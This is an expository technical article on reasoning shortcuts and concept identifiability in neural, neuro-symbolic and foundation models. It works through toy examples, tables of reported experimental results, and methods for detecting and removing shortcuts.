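With a learned layer, exact recovery leaves no shortcuts only because all four scenes are in the training data. Suppose red lights and pedestrians always appear together in training, as they might if every photograph came from a busy crossing. Even if the extractor is right about both concepts in every possible scene, four inference layers fit the data:

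| Learned rule | Neither | Both | Red light only | Pedestrian only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for either (correct) | go | stop | stop | stop |
| Stop only for both together | go | stop | go | go |
| Stop for red lights | go | stop | stop | go |
| Stop for pedestrians | go | stop | go | stop |

The three wrong rules predict every training label correctly, but two of them would make the car drive at a pedestrian when there is no red light. Bortolotti and colleagues make the general point that if two concepts are strongly correlated, the layer can use either one, regardless of the true rule.

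The example makes the generous assumption that the concepts are correct even in scenes that never occur in training. Marconato and colleagues warn that a flexible extractor can fit all the concept annotations it receives and still be wrong on other combinations. If annotations cover only "neither" and "both", the extractor can map each of the two missing scenes to any of four concept vectors. With the four layers, this gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 models that fit the labels and annotations. Only two of them have the intended semantics, one with the right names and one with the names swapped.

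Bortolotti and colleagues tested a case of this kind with handwritten digits. They trained a concept bottleneck model to decide whether the sum of two digits was odd, using data that never paired an even first digit with an odd second one, and then tested it on those pairs. In some runs they gave the extractor the correct digits as labels (concept supervision). In others they trained the layer to give the correct answer for the true digits (knowledge supervision). The table gives F1 scores.

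| Supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, even–odd pairs | Learned rule on true digits, even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Knowledge only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without supervision, the model was wrong on nearly every even–odd pair. One likely reason is that the rule "the first digit is odd and the second is even" fits all the training pairs and is simpler than the true rule. A single linear threshold on the two parities can compute the shortcut rule but not whether the sum is odd.

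Full concept supervision raised the score only to 0.40. It specifies what the extractor should output for each digit, but a complete rule has 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits. The training data include no examples of the 25 pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. If the layer is an unconstrained lookup table, $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) different rules fit the training data equally well, and only one of them is correct.

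With both kinds of supervision, the model predicted the labels of even–odd pairs almost perfectly, but its rule scored only 0.69 on the true digits, with a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. This is surprising, because if the extractor reads the digits correctly, a layer that gives the right answer for the extractor's output should also give it for the true digits. The rule score depends on an automatic step that matches learned concepts to true ones, so a few bad matches could explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that the layer works for the extractor's probabilities but not for digits stated with certainty.

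Language models can fail in a similar way. Marconato and colleagues discuss a question about where in the Orange Free State the person who wrote *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A model is meant to identify J. R. R. Tolkien and then his birthplace, Bloemfontein. It can skip the first step because "Orange Free State" already points to Bloemfontein. Jiang and Bansal found in 2019 that models trained on some datasets of such questions often matched keywords like this. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these cases may be related to joint shortcuts with correct concepts and a wrong rule, though nobody has made the connection precise.

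### Log-posteriors and spurious cues

The next-token theorem of Liu and colleagues approximately identifies the concepts' log-posteriors, not the concepts themselves. Even if the approximation were perfect, a log-posterior would include every cue that predicted the concept in the training data.

Suppose half of the training texts are harmful requests, but 90% of those containing the word "kill" are. If the word $w$ and the rest of the text are independent once we know whether the request is harmful ($c=1$) or not ($c=0$), the log-odds split into three parts:

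$$\log\frac{p(c=1\mid x)}{p(c=0\mid x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(c=1)}{p(c=0)}}_{0} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(w\mid c=1)}{p(w\mid c=0)}}_{\log 9\,\approx\,2.2} + \log\frac{p(\text{rest}\mid c=1)}{p(\text{rest}\mid c=0)}.$$

The word adds 2.2 whether or not the text expresses a harmful intention, so "How do I kill a frozen program?" gets the same increase as a threat that uses the word. If the rest of the text contributes −1, the probability of harm rises from 27% to 77%. If the rest contributes −7, it rises only from 0.1% to 0.8%. The word therefore changes the probability most when the rest of the text is ambiguous.

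The 77% is the correct probability for texts like those in the model's training data. It becomes wrong if people use the model where "kill" is equally common in harmless and harmful requests, for example in a programming forum. The word should add nothing there, but the representation still includes the 2.2. A classifier that relies on this log-posterior uses a shortcut in the ordinary sense, even though the log-posterior is perfectly identified.

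The theorems about filtered datasets and class labels avoid this problem by assuming that the input determines the true concept values. If a photograph leaves no doubt about whether there is a red light, a correlated cue can't change the probability that there is one. Liu and colleagues allow for doubt, so correlated cues can change the probability. Their experiments with 27 word-pair concepts don't test for such cues, because the words in each pair are meant to differ in only one concept, and anything they share cancels when one representation is subtracted from the other.

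### Probes trained on correlated labels

If a guarantee identifies the concepts only up to a linear map, someone still has to find each concept's direction with labelled examples, usually by training a linear probe. This step can also introduce a shortcut. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even if the representation already separates the concepts and the right coordinates predict the label perfectly.

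Suppose a representation has one coordinate for the red light and one for the pedestrian, each positive if the thing is present and negative if it is absent. We want a probe for red lights and have four labelled photographs:

| Photograph (red light, pedestrian) | Label | Distance from boundary, red light only | Distance from boundary, sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | red light | 1 | 1.41 |
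| (−1, −1) | no red light | 1 | 1.41 |
| (3, −1) | red light | 3 | 1.41 |
| (−3, 1) | no red light | 3 | 1.41 |

A max-margin classifier chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. Here it chooses the sum, because the smallest distance is 1.41 instead of 1. A photograph of a dim red light and a clearly empty road, at (1, −2), then scores −1, so the probe classifies it as having no red light. Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin probe always uses other features if they separate the examples closest to the clean boundary, as the pedestrian coordinate does for the first two photographs. This result also matters for ordinary probes, because logistic regression on separable data converges to the max-margin solution under mild conditions if training continues indefinitely.

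The result also depends on the scale of each coordinate, which the guarantees don't fix. If another model stored the pedestrian coordinate as 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1, the same training method would give pedestrians a hundredth of the weight and classify the dim red light correctly. The two models themselves could make identical predictions. If a guarantee holds up to order and scale, a user can avoid this problem by choosing a single coordinate instead of fitting a probe to all of them. In the example, the sign of the red-light coordinate matches all four labels, while the sign of the pedestrian coordinate matches only two. This works unless the two concepts coincide in every labelled example.

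Kumar and colleagues tested the practical consequences with a method that removes a concept from a representation by repeatedly training a probe to detect it and deleting the direction the probe finds. They applied it to classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so removing the concept should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". Accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the concept was correlated with the correct answer, but not when the two were uncorrelated. This suggests that the probes had found directions the main task needed. For comparison, the researchers trained a clean probe on only examples with the same main-task label, so that the label could not help predict the concept.

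In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurately a probe can detect a concept when none of its positive training examples contain that concept. Using the image classifier ResNet50, they trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of objects, collected images that it wrongly flagged as containing the object, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, where guessing gives 50%. The average cosine between the directions of the two probes for each object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

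This is good evidence that accuracy alone can't show what a probe detects. The cosine is weaker evidence, because the ordinary probe selected the wrong probe's training images. Some of those images may also contain similar objects, such as cows instead of horses, and not just the same background.

Language-model probes show similar problems:

- **Harmful requests.** *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes in four model families. They were clearly better than word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. There they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.
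- **Truthfulness.** Earlier work reviewed in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that truth probes can fail on negated statements. One suggested explanation is that they detect features that happened to correlate with truth in their training data.
- **Language proficiency.** According to *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that grade learners' writing scored 37.9% lower outside their training distribution. The paper suspects that they relied on cues such as the language and topic of a text.

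None of these failures shows that the representation lacks the right concept. In the red-light example, the representation has a perfect coordinate for red lights, and only the probe is wrong. For harmful requests, either a badly fitted probe or a cue inside the log-posterior could produce the false alarms, and we can't tell which from the false-alarm rate alone.

### Finding and repairing a faulty rule

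The best argument for the guarantees is that they exclude the errors no inference layer can repair, such as merging "red light only" with "pedestrian only". A swapped name or a wrong rule is much easier to fix, because the representation still contains the necessary information.

Recovered concepts also make a faulty rule easier to find. After matching the learned concepts to their names, an engineer can enter any combination directly into the layer, without a photograph of it. The car's rule has only four entries. If red lights and pedestrians always appeared together in training, the two untested entries are easy to list, and anyone who knows the traffic rules can say what the car should do in each.

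The digit experiment supports this, since teaching the layer the right rule helped with even–odd pairs only when the extractor supplied the digits the rule was about.

The same holds for formal verification, in which a program proves that a model always satisfies some property. Marconato and colleagues give the example of checking that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians. A proof about the extractor's "pedestrian" output is about pedestrians if the extractor has recovered and named its concepts correctly, but about red lights if it has swapped the two concepts.

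The table lists the main guarantees covered so far and the shortcuts that can survive even when all their assumptions hold.

| Guarantee | What it recovers | What remains open | Shortcuts that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal next-token predictions (Roeder and colleagues) | The part of the last layer that affects predictions, as shared by different models | A linear map, and any link to the true concepts | Merged concepts or spurious cues common to all the models; probes fitted to correlated labels |
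| Next-token prediction with a model of text (Liu and colleagues) | Approximate log-posteriors of the concepts | Linear mixing, and differences that do not affect the next token | Spurious cues; merged concepts; probes fitted to correlated labels |
| Middle layers (Nelson and colleagues) | Agreement between two networks, within a tolerance | A rotation, reflection or shift, and any link to the true concepts | Any shortcut that both networks share |
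| Filtered datasets (Rajendran and colleagues) | The chosen concepts | Order, scale and zero point | Swapped or rescaled concepts under a fixed rule; a wrong learned rule for missing combinations |
| Pairs of texts (Joshi and colleagues) | Changes in the concepts that vary | Order and scale | Swapped or rescaled concepts under a fixed rule; a wrong learned rule for missing combinations |
| Class labels with structural diversity (Zheng, Xie and Zhang) | Each concept that depends on the class | Order and a one-to-one recoding of each | Swapped or recoded concepts under a fixed rule; a wrong learned rule for missing combinations |
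| Class labels without structural diversity (Zheng, Xie and Zhang) | Some concepts separately, others in part | Mixing among the rest | Confusion between mixed concepts, if the task needs to distinguish them; a wrong learned rule for missing combinations |
| Sparse dictionary learning (Squires and Ravikumar) | Sparse features | Order and scale | Features that differ from the concepts a person has in mind; a wrong learned rule for missing combinations |
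| A task without deterministic joint shortcuts (Bortolotti and colleagues) | The concepts and the inference layer | Order and a one-to-one recoding of each concept, which the layer undoes | None, if the model fits the data perfectly |

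## What happens to shortcuts when the guarantees do not hold?

Real training data rarely meet every assumption in these theorems, so most foundation models fall outside the guarantees. Their concepts can still be correct, because the theorems give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for recovering a concept. For example, when the diversity condition for class labels failed for concept C, independence within classes still determined C. Showing that concepts are not identifiable requires constructing a second model that fits equally well but has different concepts, as in the rotation of brightness and size.

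Even if such a model exists, training may never find it. The correct extractor is one of the 27 remappings that fit the car's labels. The architecture, the optimiser, the random starting weights and any bias towards simple functions determine which one training reaches, so we can't work out how likely the shortcuts are just by counting them.

The consequences depend on which assumption fails. The data may vary too little to separate the concepts, the model may fit the data only approximately, or the assumed data-generating process may be wrong.

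### Data that vary too little

When data lack variety, partial guarantees still apply to the concepts they separate, so only the remaining concepts can be confused. But in the theory, a combination of concepts counts as present however rare it is. Suppose only one photograph in a thousand shows a red light without a pedestrian or a pedestrian without a red light. All four combinations can still occur, so the fixed "or" rule allows 26 reasoning shortcuts. If the rare photographs disappear, the extractor can map each of the two missing scenes to any of the four combinations, and the number rises to 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 − 1 = 47.

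In practice, the change is less abrupt. A random sample of 1,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions, and a network that gets the few exceptions in its training data wrong loses almost no accuracy. Training may therefore go wrong well before the exceptions vanish, although the theoretical count changes only when they do.

Mueller and colleagues measured this gradual decline for methods that extract concepts from an already trained language model. They generated 382,459 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain by repeating sentences that had both. They trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the representations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

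Scores for the probes began to fall when the correlation rose above 0.5, but the probes still recovered the concepts best until it reached about 0.9. Shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of texts, kept a steady average score up to a correlation of 1. This is surprising, because two properties that always coincide in the data can't be told apart from that data alone. The language models may have already separated the properties, since they were trained on ordinary text and only the data for the extraction step were skewed.

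The same experiments exposed a problem that correlations do not reveal. Most autoencoder features responded to a single concept, but a classifier generally needed about ten features to detect a concept as well as it could. When Mueller and colleagues changed the best feature for one concept, they often altered several other concepts. A feature may therefore be good enough for monitoring a concept but poor for changing it.

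### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

Two language models with exactly the same predictions have linearly related last layers, provided their token vectors are diverse enough. But separately trained models never agree exactly. Nelson and colleagues' near-identifiability allows for small differences, but only between models that minimise the loss. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the predictions are close but not identical.

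They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities two models assign, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Ordinary training minimises this divergence between the data and the model, up to a constant. They proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

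A classifier with four labels and a two-dimensional representation shows how. The table gives the representation of each kind of image in two models. Each label's vector points in the same direction as the representations of its images but has length $\rho$.

| Image | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Horse | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

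For a photograph of a truck, both models give "truck" a score of $\rho$ and "horse" a score of 0. The first model gives "car" 0 and "ship" $-\rho$, while the second swaps these two scores. With $\rho = 10$, both models assign the correct label a probability of 0.9999, so they differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.0001. The KL divergence between their predictions is 0.033 for $\rho = 5$, 0.0005 for $\rho = 10$ and 0.000005 for $\rho = 15$.

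The representations don't change as $\rho$ grows. Trucks and ships are opposite each other in the first model and at right angles in the second, so no linear map can turn one model's representations into the other's. A linear probe can also separate road vehicles (trucks and cars) from ships and horses in the first model but not in the second.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a similar construction. As they increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at or below 0.001. They also prove that, if every input has a single correct label, both models in such a pair can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.

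Their example from real training is less conclusive. They trained an image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using two-dimensional representations. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other, and the canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. The two models had almost the same test loss, so similar performance did not produce similar representations here. But the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, which isn't small, so the pair is not an instance of the theorem.

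Language models are partly protected, because text often leaves several plausible next tokens, and matching their probabilities restricts the representation. But most of the vocabulary has a probability near zero in any context, and large disagreements about those tokens barely change the training loss.

To get a positive result, Nielsen and colleagues needed a distance that gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. Their distance compares the two models' log-probabilities after rescaling each label by how much its log-odds vary across inputs. It is roughly the largest standard deviation of the resulting differences, together with a similar comparison across labels. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between suitably transformed representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the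 bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00012.

The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. Let $u(x)$ be a model's list of label scores for input $x$, shifted so that they average zero. Then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb E\,\|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2.$$

In the truck example this distance is $\sqrt2\,\rho$, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks. The paper also bounds how much of a concept can be lost. Suppose a linear probe on the first model gives exactly the concept probabilities $p_h$. Then the best linear probe on the second model, with probabilities $q$, satisfies

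$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, q) \le \tfrac12 \|A\|^2\, d_{\text{logit}}^2.$$

The matrix $A$ expresses the first probe's weights as combinations of that model's label vectors, so a concept that depends on large combinations of these vectors is less well protected.

A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance if every label has probability at least $\tau$, but the conversion factor is $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 0.00002, so the factor is at least 23 million, and even a KL divergence of 0.01 gives no useful bound on the logit distance.

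Nielsen and colleagues showed the practical difference in an experiment with images of birds. They trained a teacher model to recognise 33 species and 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour. They then trained student models to imitate only the teacher's species predictions, using different measures of closeness, and tested whether a linear classifier could still recover the attributes from the students' representations.

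| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 0.03, so the student with the best species accuracy had lost nearly all the attribute information. The teacher's predictions evidently contained much of this information, because the other students recovered it from them. Anyone who checked only species accuracy would have chosen the student with the worst concepts.

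The experiment used ten-dimensional representations, and the researchers have not yet tried it on language models. They note that other studies find linear similarity between models trained in the ordinary way, which the weak KL bound can't explain. Something else about training may favour this similarity. In the 2025 simulations, for example, wider networks learned more similar representations, with less variation between runs.

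### When the assumed data model is wrong

With too little variety or an imperfect fit, the correct solution is still available, but a false assumption about the data can make a wrong solution fit the training labels better. Suppose the drivers in the car's training data also stop for cyclists, but the fixed rule covers only red lights and pedestrians. When a cyclist is alone on the road, the correct concepts are "no red light, no pedestrian", and the rule gives "go". To predict the label "stop", the extractor has to report a red light or a pedestrian that isn't there, and more data and longer training would only reinforce this error.

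Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found cases like this in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They compared two extractors of concepts, which they call symbols, for the same fixed program. One was a network trained only on the final answers, and the other was a foundation model prompted without further training.

One task was to identify a plant from a photograph of a leaf, using a decision tree for the leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one leaf, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported a smooth edge, and the decision tree gave the wrong species. The trained network reported a finely serrated edge, which led to the right species, although the photograph doesn't clearly show serrations. In such cases, most human judges rejected the trained network's descriptions of the edge and the shape. The judges barely agreed with each other about its descriptions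 of texture.

Another task was to work out family relationships from a story. Gemini extracted the correct facts from one story, but the program could not derive the answer from them. The trained network invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son and got the answer right.

Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination. On questions that the trained system answered correctly and the prompted one got wrong, the trained network's symbols were correct in none of the family cases, 16% of the leaf cases and 14% of the simple-object cases. Selecting these questions favours finding errors, so the figures do not measure the symbols' overall accuracy. The object cases also include ordinary reasoning shortcuts, in which the program ignored the object that the network had misread.

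In Stein and colleagues' experiments, the symbols that the researchers call hallucinated came from the trained networks, although Marconato and colleagues cite the work for the claim that prompted language models hallucinate symbols. The prompted models also made mistakes, but no training signal rewarded them for a convenient misreading. The results are therefore a reason for caution about training through a faulty rule, and mildly encouraging about foundation models.

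### Does pre-training remove shortcuts?

Marconato and colleagues conjecture that pre-training has the same effect as two known remedies for reasoning shortcuts. Captions would act as concept labels, and predicting many different things would act as training on many tasks at once.

In the car example, the stopping rule alone allows 27 remappings. Suppose the same extractor must also serve the ambulance, which during an emergency stops only for pedestrians. The car stops and the ambulance goes only when there is a red light and no pedestrian, so the extractor must identify that scene correctly. Only two scenes can still be confused, a pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 remappings, three of which are shortcuts. Captions that distinguish these two scenes would eliminate all three.

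But people don't write captions to tell apart the scenes a traffic rule covers. A photograph captioned "a busy crossing" could show any of the three scenes in which the car must stop. So how far the conjecture holds depends on which concepts people mention and how often.

Some evidence supports it. *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (2024) concludes from several tests, including human judgements, that models trained on images and text capture elementary visual concepts. In experiments by Stein and colleagues, the best prompted system beat the best trained one by 39 percentage points on family relationships and 15 on simple objects. The prompted system did worse on leaves and two handwriting tasks, though the gap generally narrowed as the foundation models got larger.

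Some of the evidence on the other side comes from using such models to replace human annotators. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) had three vision-language models label the concepts in three image datasets and compared the results with the datasets' own labels. Each cell gives precision (the share of reported concepts that were correct) followed by recall (the share of true concepts that the model reported), averaged over concepts.

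| Model | Computer-generated shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The results were worst for the shapes, even though their concepts were ones such as colour and shape, which Marconato and colleagues used to illustrate the conjecture. The models' training data must have included plenty of colours, so Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial images differ too much from that data. If so, pre-training teaches a concept for the kinds of images it covers, and the concept may fail on other kinds.

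They also trained concept bottleneck models on labels or similarity scores from the vision-language models. On the faces, these models predicted gender from 39 other attributes and scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the final label. Their concept scores were between 0.32 and 0.51, compared with 0.75 for a model trained on human labels. The concept score is an area under the ROC curve, for which guessing normally gives 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 suggest reversed or rescaled outputs, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

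A model can predict well from poor concepts because a concept's output can contain other information. Debole and colleagues tested for this leakage by predicting the label from the concepts that should be least related to it. One model scored 0.96 at detecting a red pill-shaped object in the artificial images, and it showed a lot of leakage. Its inference layer could therefore use the output for "blue wall" as evidence about the object. However, the model trained on human labels also leaked information, so poor annotation is not the only cause.

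The vision-language models in this study were small, and Debole and colleagues expect larger ones to do better. But *Concepts Worth Having* (May 2026) still describes such labels as unreliable and proposes correcting them with a few human annotations.

Wüst, Woydt and colleagues used a harder test in *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024). A Bongard problem shows two groups of six simple drawings, and the solver must state the rule that distinguishes the groups. The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 43 of the 100 classic problems, and the next best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 31. None of the models solved a problem in which the shapes were on the right of each drawing in one group and on the left in the other.

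The models may have recognized the concepts and still failed to find the rules, because finding a rule also requires thinking of the right hypothesis. When o1 could choose from a list of ten possible rules, it solved 91 problems. Wüst and colleagues therefore gave the models the correct concepts and asked which one applied to each drawing, and the models still made mistakes. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores may not describe models in late 2026.

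### Concepts that both halves of a model know

Many vision-language models use an adapter to join an image network and a language network that were trained separately. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when both networks represent a concept that is missing from the captioned images used to join them. They removed simple concepts such as pizza, umbrella and toothbrush from this joint training data, then asked the combined model about photographs of them.

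| Model | Detection without the concept in joint training | Detection with the full data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Captioning, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The large model described a pizza acceptably, as a round pie with a crust, but it described a woman with an umbrella as holding a colourful kite. The image network had learned to classify all these objects, so the information was available. Learning to connect thousands of other concepts to words did not reliably connect the ones missing from the captions. For the conjecture, this means that captions help mainly with the concepts they mention.

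The larger model did better, but it also had different image and language networks and different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. The researchers argue on other grounds that scale will not remove the mismatch. They collected images for 746 concepts that appear in analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, while image models did so less than 45% of the time. They also prove that a linear map can match two sets of representations only if every exact linear relationship in the first set also holds in the second.

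That theorem is less conclusive than it sounds because real analogies hold only approximately. If an image representation has more than 746 dimensions, the concept vectors may satisfy no exact linear relationship, and a linear map could then fit them all. Such a map might only memorise the pairs, so the experiment with missing concepts is the better evidence.

Their other argument is that images and captions contain different information, however large the models are. For example, the word "green" doesn't specify a shade. This makes perfect alignment implausible, but avoiding a shortcut may not require it. To tell a red light from a green one, a model needs only the difference between red and green, which the words do specify. Scaling up also usually adds more captioned images, so fewer concepts go unmentioned.

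To see whether misalignment matters more widely, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image networks. Versions whose image and language representations were better aligned did better on four benchmarks of common visual failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. Alignment had almost no relationship with scores on Bongard problems, which suggests that poor scores on those have more to do with reasoning. The researchers did not test whether improving a given model's alignment would reduce its failures, and none of the studies in this debate tested a frontier model from 2026.

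### The missing theorem

None of these results gives the number or probability of shortcuts in a foundation model as a function of how badly an assumption fails. The bound on lost concepts by Nielsen and colleagues comes closest, since it weakens gradually as two models' predictions diverge. But it compares the models with each other, so it would bound the error against the true concepts only if one of them were known to encode those concepts correctly.

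Without a list of a foundation model's concepts, nobody can count its shortcuts as we did for the car. Estimating the probability that a model learns a shortcut would also require a theory of which solutions training favours. The bird experiment shows why fit alone can't provide that theory. All three student models predicted the species about equally well, but whether they preserved the attributes depended on the loss function.

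## How can the remaining shortcuts be detected and removed?

Finding a shortcut that fits the training data perfectly requires further information, such as the rule behind the labels, a second model, some labelled concepts, or examples that the model gets wrong.

### Counting shortcuts and comparing models

When we know a task's rule, we can count its shortcuts before training, as with the car, but there are soon too many remappings to check one by one. Two yes-or-no concepts have 4⁴ = 256 deterministic remappings, three have about 17 million, and four have 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The tool countrss therefore writes the conditions as a logical formula with one solution for each remapping that meets them, then estimates the number of solutions. Marconato and colleagues note that it assumes the extractor processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. *Constraint-Based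 Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proposes a procedure that determines only whether any shortcut exists.

Another approach is to compare several trained extractors, as in the playing-card experiment. In a task with a fixed rule and no shortcuts, all extractors that fit perfectly must output the same concepts, so disagreement among them shows that the labels do not uniquely determine the concepts. Agreement does not rule out shortcuts, because every run may have learned the same one.

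Disagreement can also have harmless causes. Extractors that fit only approximately may disagree because they were trained too little, and when the rule is learned, extractors may differ only in how they label the same concepts.

Testing on combinations missing from training can expose a wrong rule, as it did in the biased sum-parity experiment. But it can't expose the car's swapped extractor, because that extractor leads to the right action in all four scenes. Finding that error takes a few labelled concepts or a different rule, such as the ambulance's.

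### Using disagreement as a warning

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues use disagreement between concept extractors to warn users about unreliable concepts in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). Their method, bears, trains several extractors that must all predict the labels well, adds a loss term that encourages them to output different concepts, and averages their predictions.

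Suppose three extractors for the car each give a different fixed output for every scene that calls for stopping: "red light only", "pedestrian only" or "both". In those scenes, their average gives each description a probability of one third. On a clear road, all three output "neither". The car still acts correctly, because all three descriptions call for stopping, but the probabilities show a user that the reason for stopping is uncertain. No model that gets every label right could be more uncertain about these concepts. Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble can always reach this maximum uncertainty, provided that inputs determine the concepts and concepts determine the labels. According to the 2026 overview, five to ten extractors are enough in practice.

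A single network that predicts each concept independently can't express this uncertainty. If it gave "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each, it would also give "neither" a probability of one quarter, and the car would sometimes drive on.

The method doesn't remove any shortcuts, and it flags every ambiguous concept, including those that an ordinary extractor might have learned correctly. Forcing extractors to disagree can also make predictions worse, which may be why the bears ensemble that Bortolotti and colleagues tested had the lowest label score on digit addition. Still, the ensemble's uncertainty is useful for deciding which concepts to label. The overview reports that it worked better for this than the uncertainty of an ordinary model, which is often confident about wrong concepts.

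### Finding spurious cues in a model's mistakes

A model's errors can help reveal ordinary shortcuts. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for spurious cues in trained image classifiers without retraining them or labelling the cues. The method needs only a set of images with class labels.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains waterbirds and landbirds, with backgrounds that match the type of bird in 95% of the training images. A classifier may therefore miss a waterbird in a forest, or mistake a landbird over the sea for a waterbird. The method works as follows:

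1. Cut the images that the model assigns to a class into patches, and record the activations of a late layer. Decompose these activations into about ten concepts with non-negative weights. One concept might respond to water and another to feathers.
2. For each misclassified image, compute how the activations would have to change to reduce the error, and move them in that direction.
3. Check which concepts this step switches on or off.

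If the model relies on water to recognise waterbirds, the step should switch the water concept on for the waterbird in the forest and off for the landbird over the sea. A concept's score is the average of two net rates: how often the step switches the concept on for missed members of the class, and how often it switches the concept off for false alarms. For example, rates of 80% and 60% give a score of 0.7. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as suspect.

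On Waterbirds, the patches that most strongly activated these concepts were mostly background. Removing the suspect concepts from the activations raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue was gender, the corresponding accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal gave 45.4%, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so that comparison is less convincing. On coloured digits, removing the suspect concepts reduced the accuracy of the worst group, and the researchers suggest this was because colour and shape were too entangled to separate.

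The method has some practical appeal, but methods that use labels for the spurious cue and retrain at least part of the model reach 87% to 93% on Waterbirds, though they use a larger network. The researchers also chose the 0.55 threshold by comparing scores with known cues, so only the later CelebA test was free of this tuning.

Because the test needs misclassified examples, it can't find reasoning shortcuts such as the car's.

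### Removing shortcuts, with a corrected example

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the main remedies with two training examples for adding handwritten digits. One shows a 4 and a 5, labeled 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2, labeled 5. The same extractor reads every digit. It can assign the 4 and the 5 any two digits that add up to 9 (10 choices), and the 3 and the 2 any two that add up to 5 (6 choices). So 60 mappings fit both labels, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

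The overview then adds the products, 20 and 6, as a second set of labels. Four mappings fit both sets, not only the correct one as the overview concludes, because sums and products don't depend on the order of the digits. An extractor can swap 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both, without changing any label. A third label for whether the first digit is larger rules out the swaps, since swapping would change the answer from "no" to "yes" for 4 and 5, and from "yes" to "no" for 3 and 2.

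Here is how several remedies compare on the same two examples:

| What training uses besides the sums | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A ban on giving two digits the same value | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
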